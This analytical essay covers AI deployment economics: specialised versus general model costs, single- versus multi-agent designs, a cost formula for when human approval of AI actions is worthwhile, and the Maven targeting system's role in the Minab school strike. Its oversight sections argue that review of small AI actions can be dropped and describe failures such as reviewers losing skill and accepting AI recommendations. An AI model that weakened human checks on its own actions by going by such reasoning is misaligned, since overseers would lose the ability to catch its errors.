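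Ember also competes directly with specialised models. In *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), Meta offers it for tool calls, routing, extracting information and small coding jobs. These jobs are similar to the calls that Belcak and colleagues wanted to give to fine-tuned models. Ember matches Haiku's score at about a third of the cost. If the cost of the general model in the earlier example fell in the same proportion, from 10 cents to about 3.4 cents a task, the $200,000 specialist would need about 14 million tasks to break even instead of 2.5 million.

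Ember's weakness on knowledge questions leaves some room for specialists. On one knowledge test, it answered only 21.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for Haiku, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but a company that needs expert knowledge would have to add it through documents or fine-tuning. On a test of automating work, however, Artificial Analysis found Ember level with Muse Wonder, which costs about fifty times as much per index task.

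*From Small to Large* (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. A thousand correct answers to medical questions cost $3.29 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.32 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Luna was only one percentage point more accurate. Among the smaller models, only DeepSeek's reached the level of human experts. But Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, gives the size of one version of V4 Flash as 304 billion parameters, about thirty times the limit that Belcak and colleagues set for a small model. Because V4 Flash is a large general model, its success is not evidence for specialised ones.

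Token prices, which suppliers charge per fragment of text, can be a poor guide to g. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported a 20% cut, from $10 to $8 per million tokens of input and from $50 to $40 per million of output. Two months earlier, *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had made reusing stored input much cheaper. If a model uses more tokens to reason, a task can cost more even when each token is cheaper. The break-even volume can therefore fall as well as rise, especially for companies that always want the newest model.

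### When specialists are worth it

Programming is probably the best commercial example of a specialised model that saves money. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk from Artificial Analysis, compares coding agents from mid-2026. The most capable ones, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cost more than $4 per task. Cursor cost less than 50 cents when it ran on Composer 2.5, its maker's own coding model. At a saving of $3.50 per task, a model that cost $50 million to develop would break even after about 14 million tasks. A company with many programmers among its customers can reach that volume, although the cheaper agent was less capable, so some of the saving would be spent on correcting its work.

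Developers of specialists can save money by starting from a model that someone else has trained. The anxiety detector in *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?*, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model, which other developers can download and adapt. But the specialist's quality then depends on the original model's. When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in October 2026, the gap between the best models overall and the best open-weight ones widened from 3 points to 12. That difference matters little for a task like sorting receipts, but for tasks near the limit of what AI can do, fine-tuning may not be enough to make up for a weaker starting model.

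Not every cheap model is evidence for Drexler's position. If the travel company replaced four fine-tuned models with Ember, its costs might fall, but its system would be less specialised. That would be consistent with Drexler's revised view, which allows one general model to play many roles, but it would not support his original claim that narrow systems would be more efficient. Better evidence for that claim would be companies that keep paying for narrow models after a general one can do the same work at a similar price. Such companies are most likely to be found where the work is high-volume and unchanging.

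Specialised models may still have a lot in common. Barnett expected most important AI systems to be built from a few foundation models, and warned that a flaw in one could carry over to every system built from it. A company that buys its two fare checkers from different suppliers may find that both suppliers fine-tuned the same model.

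## Whether dividing a task among agents helps or hurts

Whether the travel company should give its four programs one workflow and one memory depends on how much is lost when one agent hands work to another, and on whether a second agent catches mistakes the first one missed. The price of models matters little. Economists and organisation theorists studied similar choices in companies long before language models existed.

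### What theories of the firm predict

Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and helped to found AI research, gave a classic argument for dividing work in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, they have to put down what they are assembling, and it falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then joins the units ten at a time. With a 1% chance of a call each time a part is added, Tempus finishes about four watches in every 100,000 attempts and takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

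Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within each part are strong and those between parts are weak. By this reasoning, dividing work among AI agents should go well for jobs like the chemist's and the accountant's, which rarely affect each other, and badly for jobs like Ngo's essay. The watch story applies less well to AI because software can save unfinished work, so an interrupted agent can usually resume where it stopped.

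In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because buying in a market has its own costs, such as those of finding a supplier and agreeing on a contract. A company takes on more work until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent should keep a step whenever the drawbacks of handing it over outweigh the benefits.

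Handing over work is unusually easy when both agents are copies of one model inside one company. They have no price to negotiate, and one can send the other its whole file in a moment. But the company still pays for each agent to read what it receives. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so having 999 agents read a 1,000-token note costs about $8. Sending them all the full record of a long project would cost far more. Agents therefore send summaries, which can leave out a fact that the next agent needs.

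Clayton Christensen, a business scholar, thought the answer changes over time. In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), he and Michael Raynor argued that when no product is good enough yet for its customers, companies that design all the parts together win, because they can adjust each part to suit the others. Once products are good enough, customers care more about price, speed and choice, and specialists who make interchangeable parts take over. If the same holds for AI, integrated agents will lead at tasks AI still does badly, and collections of services will replace them task by task as AI improves. Shah predicted the reverse order, with services first and integrated systems later.

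Christensen's theory is harder to apply to foundation models than to computers or cars. When a developer improves its general model, the model gets better at thousands of tasks at once, including many where it was already good enough. A customer who no longer needs the best performance can also buy a smaller general model from the same developer instead of assembling a system from parts.

### The reliability of long tasks

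An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing a 50-step job without a mistake, assuming that every step has to succeed and errors are independent. If checks catch and repair 80% of errors, the share of steps that stay wrong falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of success rises to about 82% (0.996⁵⁰).

The job has 50 steps whether one agent does it or several. Dividing it may improve checking, because a separate checker can catch errors that an agent misses in its own work, but every handoff can introduce a new error. Suppose an agent repairs half of its own errors, a separate checker repairs 80%, and each handoff loses an essential detail 2% of the time.

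| Design | Errors repaired | Handoffs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no checks | None | 0 | 36% |
| One agent checking its own work | 50% | 0 | 61% |
| Several agents with a separate checker | 80% | 10 | 67% |
| Several agents with a separate checker | 80% | 20 | 55% |

The divided system beats the self-checking agent when it needs ten handoffs but loses when it needs twenty. If the single agent learned to repair 80% of its own errors, it would beat the divided system in either case. The rates are invented, but small changes in them reverse the result, so experiments on different tasks might well disagree.

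Real errors are rarely independent. One misread instruction can spoil a dozen steps, which concentrates the errors in fewer runs and makes a perfect run more likely than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where all 50 steps fail together 2% of the time, 98% of runs succeed. But shared causes make checking less useful. A second checker that repaired 80% of the errors the first one missed would raise the chance of success from 82% to 96%. As with the two fare checkers, that gain disappears if both miss the same errors, which two copies of one model may well do.

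Copies of one model don't always make the same mistakes, because a model's answers can vary from one try to the next. Comparing answers from several copies can expose mistakes that vary in this way, but not those the model makes every time.

### Search and code

In June 2025, two companies that build agents gave seemingly opposite advice within days of each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and sends subagents to look in different places at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, this system did 90.2% better than a single agent.

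The team also used far more computation. Anthropic found that the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variation in results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Its single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Part of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens. The subagents made this possible, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and each subagent had its own limit.

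Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post by its co-founder Walden Yan called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to a summary, *Cognition / Devin*, the post's main principle is to share the full record of an agent's work, because an agent that receives only a message about its own part can't see the decisions behind it. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) gives Yan's example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. If one agent draws the background and another makes the bird, each may do a reasonable job and the parts may still not fit together.

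Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between searching and coding. Two agents can look up the directors of two companies without affecting each other, and the lead agent can put both lists in one report. When two agents edit the same program, each keeps making small decisions that the other has to match. Anthropic itself said that most coding has fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does.

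Yan later revised his advice. Ten months after the original post, Cognition reported success with a narrower class of multi-agent systems, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one at a time changes the code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the arrangements Cognition used. In one, a separate agent reviews the first agent's work. In another, a small, fast model does most of the work and calls on a larger one for help with hard parts. Both divide the thinking but keep the decisions that must fit together in one place.

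### Experiments that try to hold the budget equal

A team that uses more compute than a single agent may do better for that reason alone. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving every design the same tools, prompts and total compute budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, except that they left one of the older models out of the two sets of computing tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and pooled their answers, agents that debated one another, agents that reported to an orchestrator, and agents that both debated and reported to an orchestrator.

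| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 57% | 35% | 17% |

These are average success rates across the models. Every kind of team did much better than a single agent at financial analysis and much worse at crafting. Across all the tasks and designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

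The agents' records help explain the two extremes. To assess a merger, one agent could read the news about regulators while another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered less. To make a stone wall in *Minecraft*, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

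Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their results fit this only loosely. Teams that debated did slightly better than a single agent at office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. No team gained much at web search or typed commands, even though a single agent was well below the threshold. Kim and colleagues consider this finding their best supported, but they treat the statistical term behind it as only a directional pattern after accounting for similarity among results on the same set of tasks.

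The paper also reports that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, so 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The share of tasks that failed was 53% with one agent, 63% with separate agents, and 54% with an orchestrator.

The budgets may not have been equal either. Kim and colleagues put every design's average at 4,800 tokens per trial, but report that teams had an overhead of 58% to 515%. Those percentages match the increase in the number of turns, from 7.2 for a single agent to 44.3 for the most elaborate team, so the teams may have used the same number of tokens in more, shorter turns. But the single agent had five times as many successes per thousand tokens as that team, which can't be right if both used the same number of tokens and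 succeeded about equally often. If the teams did use more, their losses look worse and their gain in finance looks less impressive. A budget of 4,800 tokens is also tiny, leaving each of four agents about two pages of text for all its reasoning and messages.

The experiment gives some idea of which errors handoffs add and which errors checks remove. Kim and colleagues sorted errors partly by using *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), which identifies 14 ways such systems go wrong and groups them under poor specification, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or inadequate verification. A single agent can also misread its instructions or stop without checking, so the list alone doesn't show that dividing the task causes these failures. In the experiment, an orchestrator reduced the rate at which agents forgot established facts to 8.3%, from between 15.8% and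 25.2% with one agent. It added coordination failures at a rate of 1.8%, which rose to 12.4% when the agents also talked directly to one another.

The reasons teams help look different with newer models and larger jobs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) had agents build whole programs from written specifications, and compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate to subagents, at equal time and at equal cost. On randomly chosen jobs, programs built with subagents passed only 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests and cost up to 3.8 times as much.

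The gain was larger on hard jobs, but a single agent could get much of it at lower cost. Some jobs came with a working version of the program to imitate, and a lone GPT-5.6 Sol recovered most of the gain when one sentence told it to probe that version first. With the later GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents helped less because single agents checked their own work more. The extra checking is like raising the single agent's repair rate in the earlier table from 50% towards 80% without adding handoffs.

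Zhang also found that a single agent made faster early progress if it periodically started a new session without its conversation history. This complicates Cognition's advice to share the full record. A long record may contain a fact that a later step needs, but it also contains every abandoned plan, which a fresh agent avoids by reading only the current code. Merging every step's memory can therefore make a system worse, even when keeping it takes no extra resources.

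Anthropic was giving its customers similar advice by October 2026, in *Building agents* (2026), an article about when to merge subagents back into a main agent. Many companies had built systems that look like their organisation charts, with an orchestrator above separate agents for invoices, shipping and returns. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's customer projects a single agent was often better than such a team, and usually cheaper and faster, if it loaded instructions and tools only when it needed them. One customer, whom Anthropic doesn't name, measured about twice the speed. Customers' reports are weaker evidence than Zhang's controlled comparison, but they come from working businesses. Customers also reported that each department tuned its own agent and nobody measured the final result, a problem that experiments tend to miss.

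The instructions that such an agent loads, which Anthropic calls skills, work as interchangeable parts. The accounts department can write and test the skill for invoices without touching the one for returns. A company can therefore have some of the modularity that Christensen expected customers to want while a single agent does all the work. But his theory doesn't fit Kim and Zhang's results well, since teams helped most on tasks that single agents did badly and lost their advantage as the agents improved.

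### A thousand copies of one model

Anthropic has also shown that a suitable task can be divided among as many as 1,000 agents. In September 2026, it published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents and one researcher had written in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt with 1,000 agents, all running an early version of the same model. They finished in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them, used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and produced a proof a seventh as long.

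One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, the last of which was the theorem itself, and told the lead to divide and assign the work. Each agent had its own isolated computer and copy of the files. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. When a helper submitted a proof, a program checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

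The first team had produced about 6 billion output tokens, so the second produced roughly 2 billion, or 2 million per agent. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, that would cost about $80,000, not counting input tokens. If all 1,000 agents were busy throughout, a single agent working at the same pace would have needed more than three years. A customer who wants the proof this week has to divide the work among agents, even if a single agent would waste less.

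Adding agents didn't help until they had a way to keep track of the project. In early attempts at the first proof, the agents lost track of what others had done and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this with a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so any agent could find an unproved statement that was ready to work on. In the second attempt, the agents organised themselves with an ordinary database instead.

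A team of 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs, but only 999 links between the lead and the helpers. Needing only those links may be why Anthropic's team could grow so much larger than the teams that Kim and colleagues tested. Their fitted formula implies that doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. They concluded that, under a fixed token budget, each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four agents. Anthropic's agents didn't have to share a budget of 4,800 tokens, and the helpers could read the database without holding a discussion.

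Smaller projects run out of separate work sooner. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests of application development, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while the total kept rising as the team grew. Eight is not necessarily the best size, because a company pays for the tokens used by every agent.

The Fermat run was a demonstration, with no single-agent run for comparison. The second team also had a newer model, a sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the first proof, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from better organisation.

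It does show that agents can share a model and a workflow without forming a system with a standing goal. These agents worked for more than a day without a person approving each step, but their task ended when Lean accepted the theorem. The software around them sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going, so some of the team's persistence came from its instructions.

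### Which jobs are worth dividing

A mathematical proof is close to an ideal task for a team of agents. Once they have fixed the exact wording of a statement, one agent can prove it without knowing how the others prove theirs. Lean rejects a faulty proof before any agent can build on it. In Simon's terms, the connections between the parts are weak, and in the reliability arithmetic, the repair rate is close to 100%. Financial research also divides well, but an orchestrator is much more likely to miss a misleading summary of a company's accounts than Lean is to accept a faulty proof.

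Dividing a task works less well when each step depends on the result of the previous one, or when one agent can already do the job and check it. Division may also hurt tasks that need many tools, because every agent has to use part of its budget to learn them, although Kim and colleagues' evidence for this is mixed. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends adding an agent only if the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost, the same test an economist would apply to a new employee. By that test, the four-agent crafting team should have had at most two agents.

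A team can benefit from dividing the work even when all its agents run the same model. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed-model teams on web search. Under an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, and in debates they scored only 2 points higher. This suggests that a company can get the advantages of a team while buying only one model. The teams mixed general models, however, so the result provides little evidence about fine-tuned specialists.

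The kind of cooperation that currently works best is also fairly close to Drexler's picture. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A helper that receives a statement and returns a proof is a bounded service, even if the lead agent that assigns the statements has a much wider view of the project.

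For the travel company, rebooking a cancelled flight is a job for one agent because the new arrival time determines which hotels are suitable, and the hotel determines whether the traveller needs a taxi. A team is better suited to finding rooms for a conference in each of forty cities, since the price of a room in Lisbon has no effect on the search in Oslo. Both jobs require a shared record of who is travelling and when, but neither requires the agents to keep working after the bookings are complete.

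## When human approval is worth its cost

A team of agents can share a workflow and still wait for a manager before it spends any money. Waiting is worthwhile for some actions and wasteful for others. Approval pays when

e × d × L > c,

where e is the chance that an action is bad, d is the share of bad actions that the reviewer catches, L is the loss the company bears when one gets through, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay.

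Suppose 1% of the bookings made by the travel company's agent are wrong, the manager catches 70% of those, and each one the manager misses costs the company $1,000. Checking a booking saves $7 on average, so a $5 review is worthwhile. If a better model halves the error rate, checking saves only $3.50 and the company should stop reviewing bookings. But suppose the same model also negotiates a $1 million contract with a hotel chain, and a bad contract would lose the whole sum. At the same error and catch rates, human approval saves $3,500 on average, so the company should still require it for the contract, even if a lawyer needs a day to read it.

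| Bad actions | Saving from checking a $1,000 booking | Smallest loss that justifies a $5 review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7.00 | $714 |
| 0.5% | $3.50 | $1,429 |
| 0.1% | $0.70 | $7,143 |
| 0.01% | $0.07 | $71,429 |

As models improve, then, companies should drop approval for small actions first and keep it for large ones. They can be even more selective if they can estimate the risk of each action. A $100 booking isn't normally worth checking, but if it has a 10% chance of being wrong because its dates clash with the traveller's calendar, a check saves $7 on average.

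Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law is about c, which in high-frequency trading is too high for approving each order to pay.

The rule counts only the company's own losses. If a wrong booking costs $1,000 but the traveller pays $600 of it, then at a 1% error rate a check saves the company $2.80 and the traveller $4.20. The company will drop the $5 check even though it saves the two of them $7 in total. Liability law can change how they share the loss, and therefore which checks the company keeps.

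### How much reviewers add

Reviewers also reject some good actions. If the manager turns down 2% of good bookings, and each mistake costs $100 because the fare goes up before anyone can rebook, wrongful rejections cost about $2 per booking reviewed. That reduces the $7 saving to about $5, which barely covers the cost of the review. The cost of wrongful rejections hardly changes as the AI improves, because nearly all the bookings were already good. Once fewer than about 0.28% of bookings are bad, review loses money even if the manager's time is free.

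Something like this happened in many experiments with earlier AI systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54.

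One set of experiments they describe used AI systems of equal accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the AI alone would make 270 mistakes in 1,000, and a person working with it would make 310. With the birds, the person would reduce the mistakes from 270 to 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Explaining the AI's answer or showing its level of confidence made no significant difference.

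If this pattern continues, approval will lose value as AI overtakes people at more tasks. But most of these experiments measured average performance, whereas a company cares more about expensive mistakes. A manager who wrongly rejects ten cheap flights but stops one ruinous contract lowers the agent's accuracy but saves the company a lot of money. People in the experiments also usually made the final choice in every case. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. On average, these combinations did slightly better than either alone, but three experiments are too few to settle whether selective approval works.

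A larger study with language models had more encouraging results. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with the answers of five models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups diagnosed cases more accurately than physicians or models alone, whether individually or in groups. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, this was because people and models made systematically different mistakes, which cancelled out.

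The system in this study, though, merged diagnoses from people and AI rather than asking a person to approve an AI's answer. The study is therefore better evidence for independent second opinions than for having a manager look at the agent's choice and click "accept". An independent opinion also takes more work, because someone has to do the whole task again. That could be worthwhile for a serious illness or a $1 million contract, but rarely for booking a flight.

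Checking everything can also use up most of the time that AI saves. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses an experiment in which eight language models together took less than an hour to extract data from thousands of published studies, work that would take a person more than 6,500 hours. Their accuracy was high for some variables and low for others. If checking an entry took a tenth as long as extracting it by hand, checking them all would take 650 hours. A research team would do better to test a sample of each variable and then check only the variables that the models often get wrong.

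Reviewers may also lose their skill. At an error rate of 0.01%, a manager who checks 200 bookings a day will see a bad one about once every 50 working days, which makes it hard to stay alert. If the manager goes from catching 70% of errors to catching 35%, an error must cause twice the loss to justify a review. The company can add deliberate errors to the bookings to keep the manager in practice and measure how many they catch. If it drops the checks instead, the manager may end up knowing too little about flights and hotels to judge the hotel contract.

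### Why several approvals may go at once

So far a person has reviewed each action, but in a longer job they may check only the final result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call a run of AI steps with one check at the end a chain. In their example, an AI finds data, analyses it and drafts a report, and a data scientist reads only the report. If the final check takes time t and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, the expected checking time is t divided by the product of those probabilities, because the worker has to try again after each failure. Adding a step makes failure more likely but doesn't require a separate check for that step.

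They give an example with three steps. The times could be in minutes.

| Step | Time for a person | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the company considers each step separately, a person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three and a person spends four minutes checking only the final result, the AI needs about four attempts on average, and the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI fails at the second step 70% of the time, and a person would do that step faster. But giving it to a person would break the chain of AI steps, and someone would then have to spend 25 minutes doing or checking the first step, which is longer than the whole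 job takes when the AI does all three.

This calculation assumes that the worker recognises every failure. If the worker caught only 70% of them, as the travel manager does, about 47% of the results they accepted would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, which is true for a data scientist who can discard a bad report but not for the travel company when it buys the wrong non-refundable ticket. Chains are therefore much safer for drafts and analyses than for actions that nobody can undo.

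The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest choice is for a person to do all four, which takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check, which cuts the total to about 24 minutes. In data on how people use AI, the team found that steps AI performs tend to come in unbroken runs, and that similar steps are more likely to go to AI in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. These patterns fit the theory, but they are correlations, and other features of those workflows may contribute to them.

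The theory also implies that a company may remove approval suddenly. Each small improvement in the model makes the current arrangement a little cheaper, until a longer chain becomes cheaper still. The company then reorganises the work and drops several checks at once. Karnofsky imagined programmers dropping review one step at a time, as the AI proved reliable at each. A company that moves to a longer chain may also stop checking a step at which the AI is still unreliable.

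*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives another reason to automate tasks together. Economists call work "O-ring" when one bad part can ruin the whole, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the individual tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

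Suppose a worker divides the day among three tasks and does each to a quality of 80%, so the product's quality is 0.8³, or 51%. A machine does each task to only 75%. If it takes over one task and the worker improves to 82% on the other two, the product gets slightly worse, at 50%. If it takes over two and the worker reaches 95% by concentrating on the third, the product improves to 53%. These invented figures show how automating either task alone can make the product worse, even when automating both would improve it.

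The same effect could strengthen selective approval. A manager who stops checking 200 flights a day has time to read the hotel contract properly. If that raises the share of bad contracts caught from 70% to 80%, the closer reading is worth another $500 per $1 million contract at an error rate of 0.5%.

### Drexler on tactics and strategy

In his 2019 report, Drexler accepts that competition will push people to give AI direct control of tactical actions, such as guiding missiles, driving vehicles and trading, because speed matters and a side that refuses to use AI may lose. He argues that strategic decisions are different because they have higher stakes, less urgency and less obvious standards of success. Leaders can keep control of these decisions and still benefit from AI, he argues, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

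Drexler argues that even when strategy has to change quickly, people can approve a plan in advance that includes very fast responses. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy allows for an immediate counterstrike. In an emergency, a leader could choose by instinct from a short list of good options. Drexler expects surprises that require an entirely new strategy at superhuman speed to be rare. Handing over increasingly important decisions would therefore bring growing risks and shrinking benefits, and he expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

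The approval rule supports much of this. If a board meeting costs $50,000 and the decision could lose $500 million, the meeting pays for itself if it has at least a 0.01% chance of preventing the loss. A few days' delay matters little to a plan that will last for years. But the board has to be able to recognise a bad plan, as does Ngo's redundant chief executive, and the experiments on fake hotel reviews are a reason to doubt that it could.

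But reviewers of strategy do more than look for mistakes. Drexler argues that the point of human oversight is to get what people want, so it is part of the work rather than an obstacle. An AI may know better than a government which plan would win a war, but it can't settle how many deaths the government should accept to win. This is a good reason for people to keep choosing, provided the options differ in ways they can understand. Drexler also concedes that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing for the wrong reasons.

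Tactics and strategy can also be hard to separate when there are many decisions. Approving thousands of targets can determine the course of a war, even though each approval may look tactical.

### The Maven targeting system

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, made this line harder to maintain. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform that runs on Palantir's software, helped forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that mistakes are inevitable because military staff have very little time to review each target.

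One strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. The mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, although the head of its Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. By late November, the Pentagon had not published its investigation.

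Accounts differ over Maven's role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which people involved in the Pentagon's review said that military records still listed the school as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven recommended attacking it, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide whether to strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision, though this is his own assessment.

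Palantir says it is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for finding gaps in the intelligence. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which summarizes American coverage, reports that some staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A commander may have approved a target that Maven recommended while each person involved assumed that someone or something else had checked the record.

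Speed alone is a poor explanation for such a failure. The school was a fixed building, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Before it began, 42 people could have spent another 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. According to 凤凰网, satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and an intelligence analyst noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

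If these reports are right, Minab is awkward for both sides of the dispute. People kept the authority to approve strikes, as Drexler expected, and competition hadn't forced them to give it to a machine. But they had time to choose carefully and apparently didn't use it. The approval rule suggests this was partly because the families in Minab bore nearly all of the loss, while the military would have borne the burden of a longer review.

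According to The Yeshiva World, Central Command has since tightened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike, and dozens of changes to Maven let it flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The automated part of this checking could be faster and more consistent than asking tired officers to reread every file. But Maven still can't correct errors in the military's main databases.

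Pressure for speed continues. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a system that would offer commanders a choice, much as Drexler recommended. How much that choice means depends on how long they spend on it. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

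It is also unclear how much the extra speed achieved. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the pace and scale of the strikes with military success. His view supports Drexler's claim that quality matters more than speed in strategy, but it also suggests leaders may give up careful review for an advantage that turns out to be small.

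Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Such checks come too late for people already hit, but without them a military can't know its error rate, so it can't tell how much review the next strike needs. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

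### Advice to a president

AI can influence decisions at the highest level of government while people keep the right to make them. Tomazin (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, relays a *Time* report that President Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in December 2025. According to an unnamed official, he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their leader, Nicolás Maduro. Grok predicted that many would welcome it. Trump ordered the operation, which took place in January, and people celebrated in the streets.

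The headline overstates what this account can establish. US forces were already attacking Venezuelan boats when Trump asked the question, and he might well have ordered the capture even without Grok's answer. A single anecdote from politics also can't show how company executives use AI. But the account fits Drexler's prediction that leaders will take advice from AI and make the decisions themselves.

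It also illustrates how little review such advice may get. The prediction about the celebrations was right, but it didn't cover what would happen afterwards, and Tomazin reports that by October Venezuelans had still not had a free election. An adviser could have put the opposite case to the president, or asked another model to do so, in less than an hour. The operation came weeks after the question, so this would not have delayed it.

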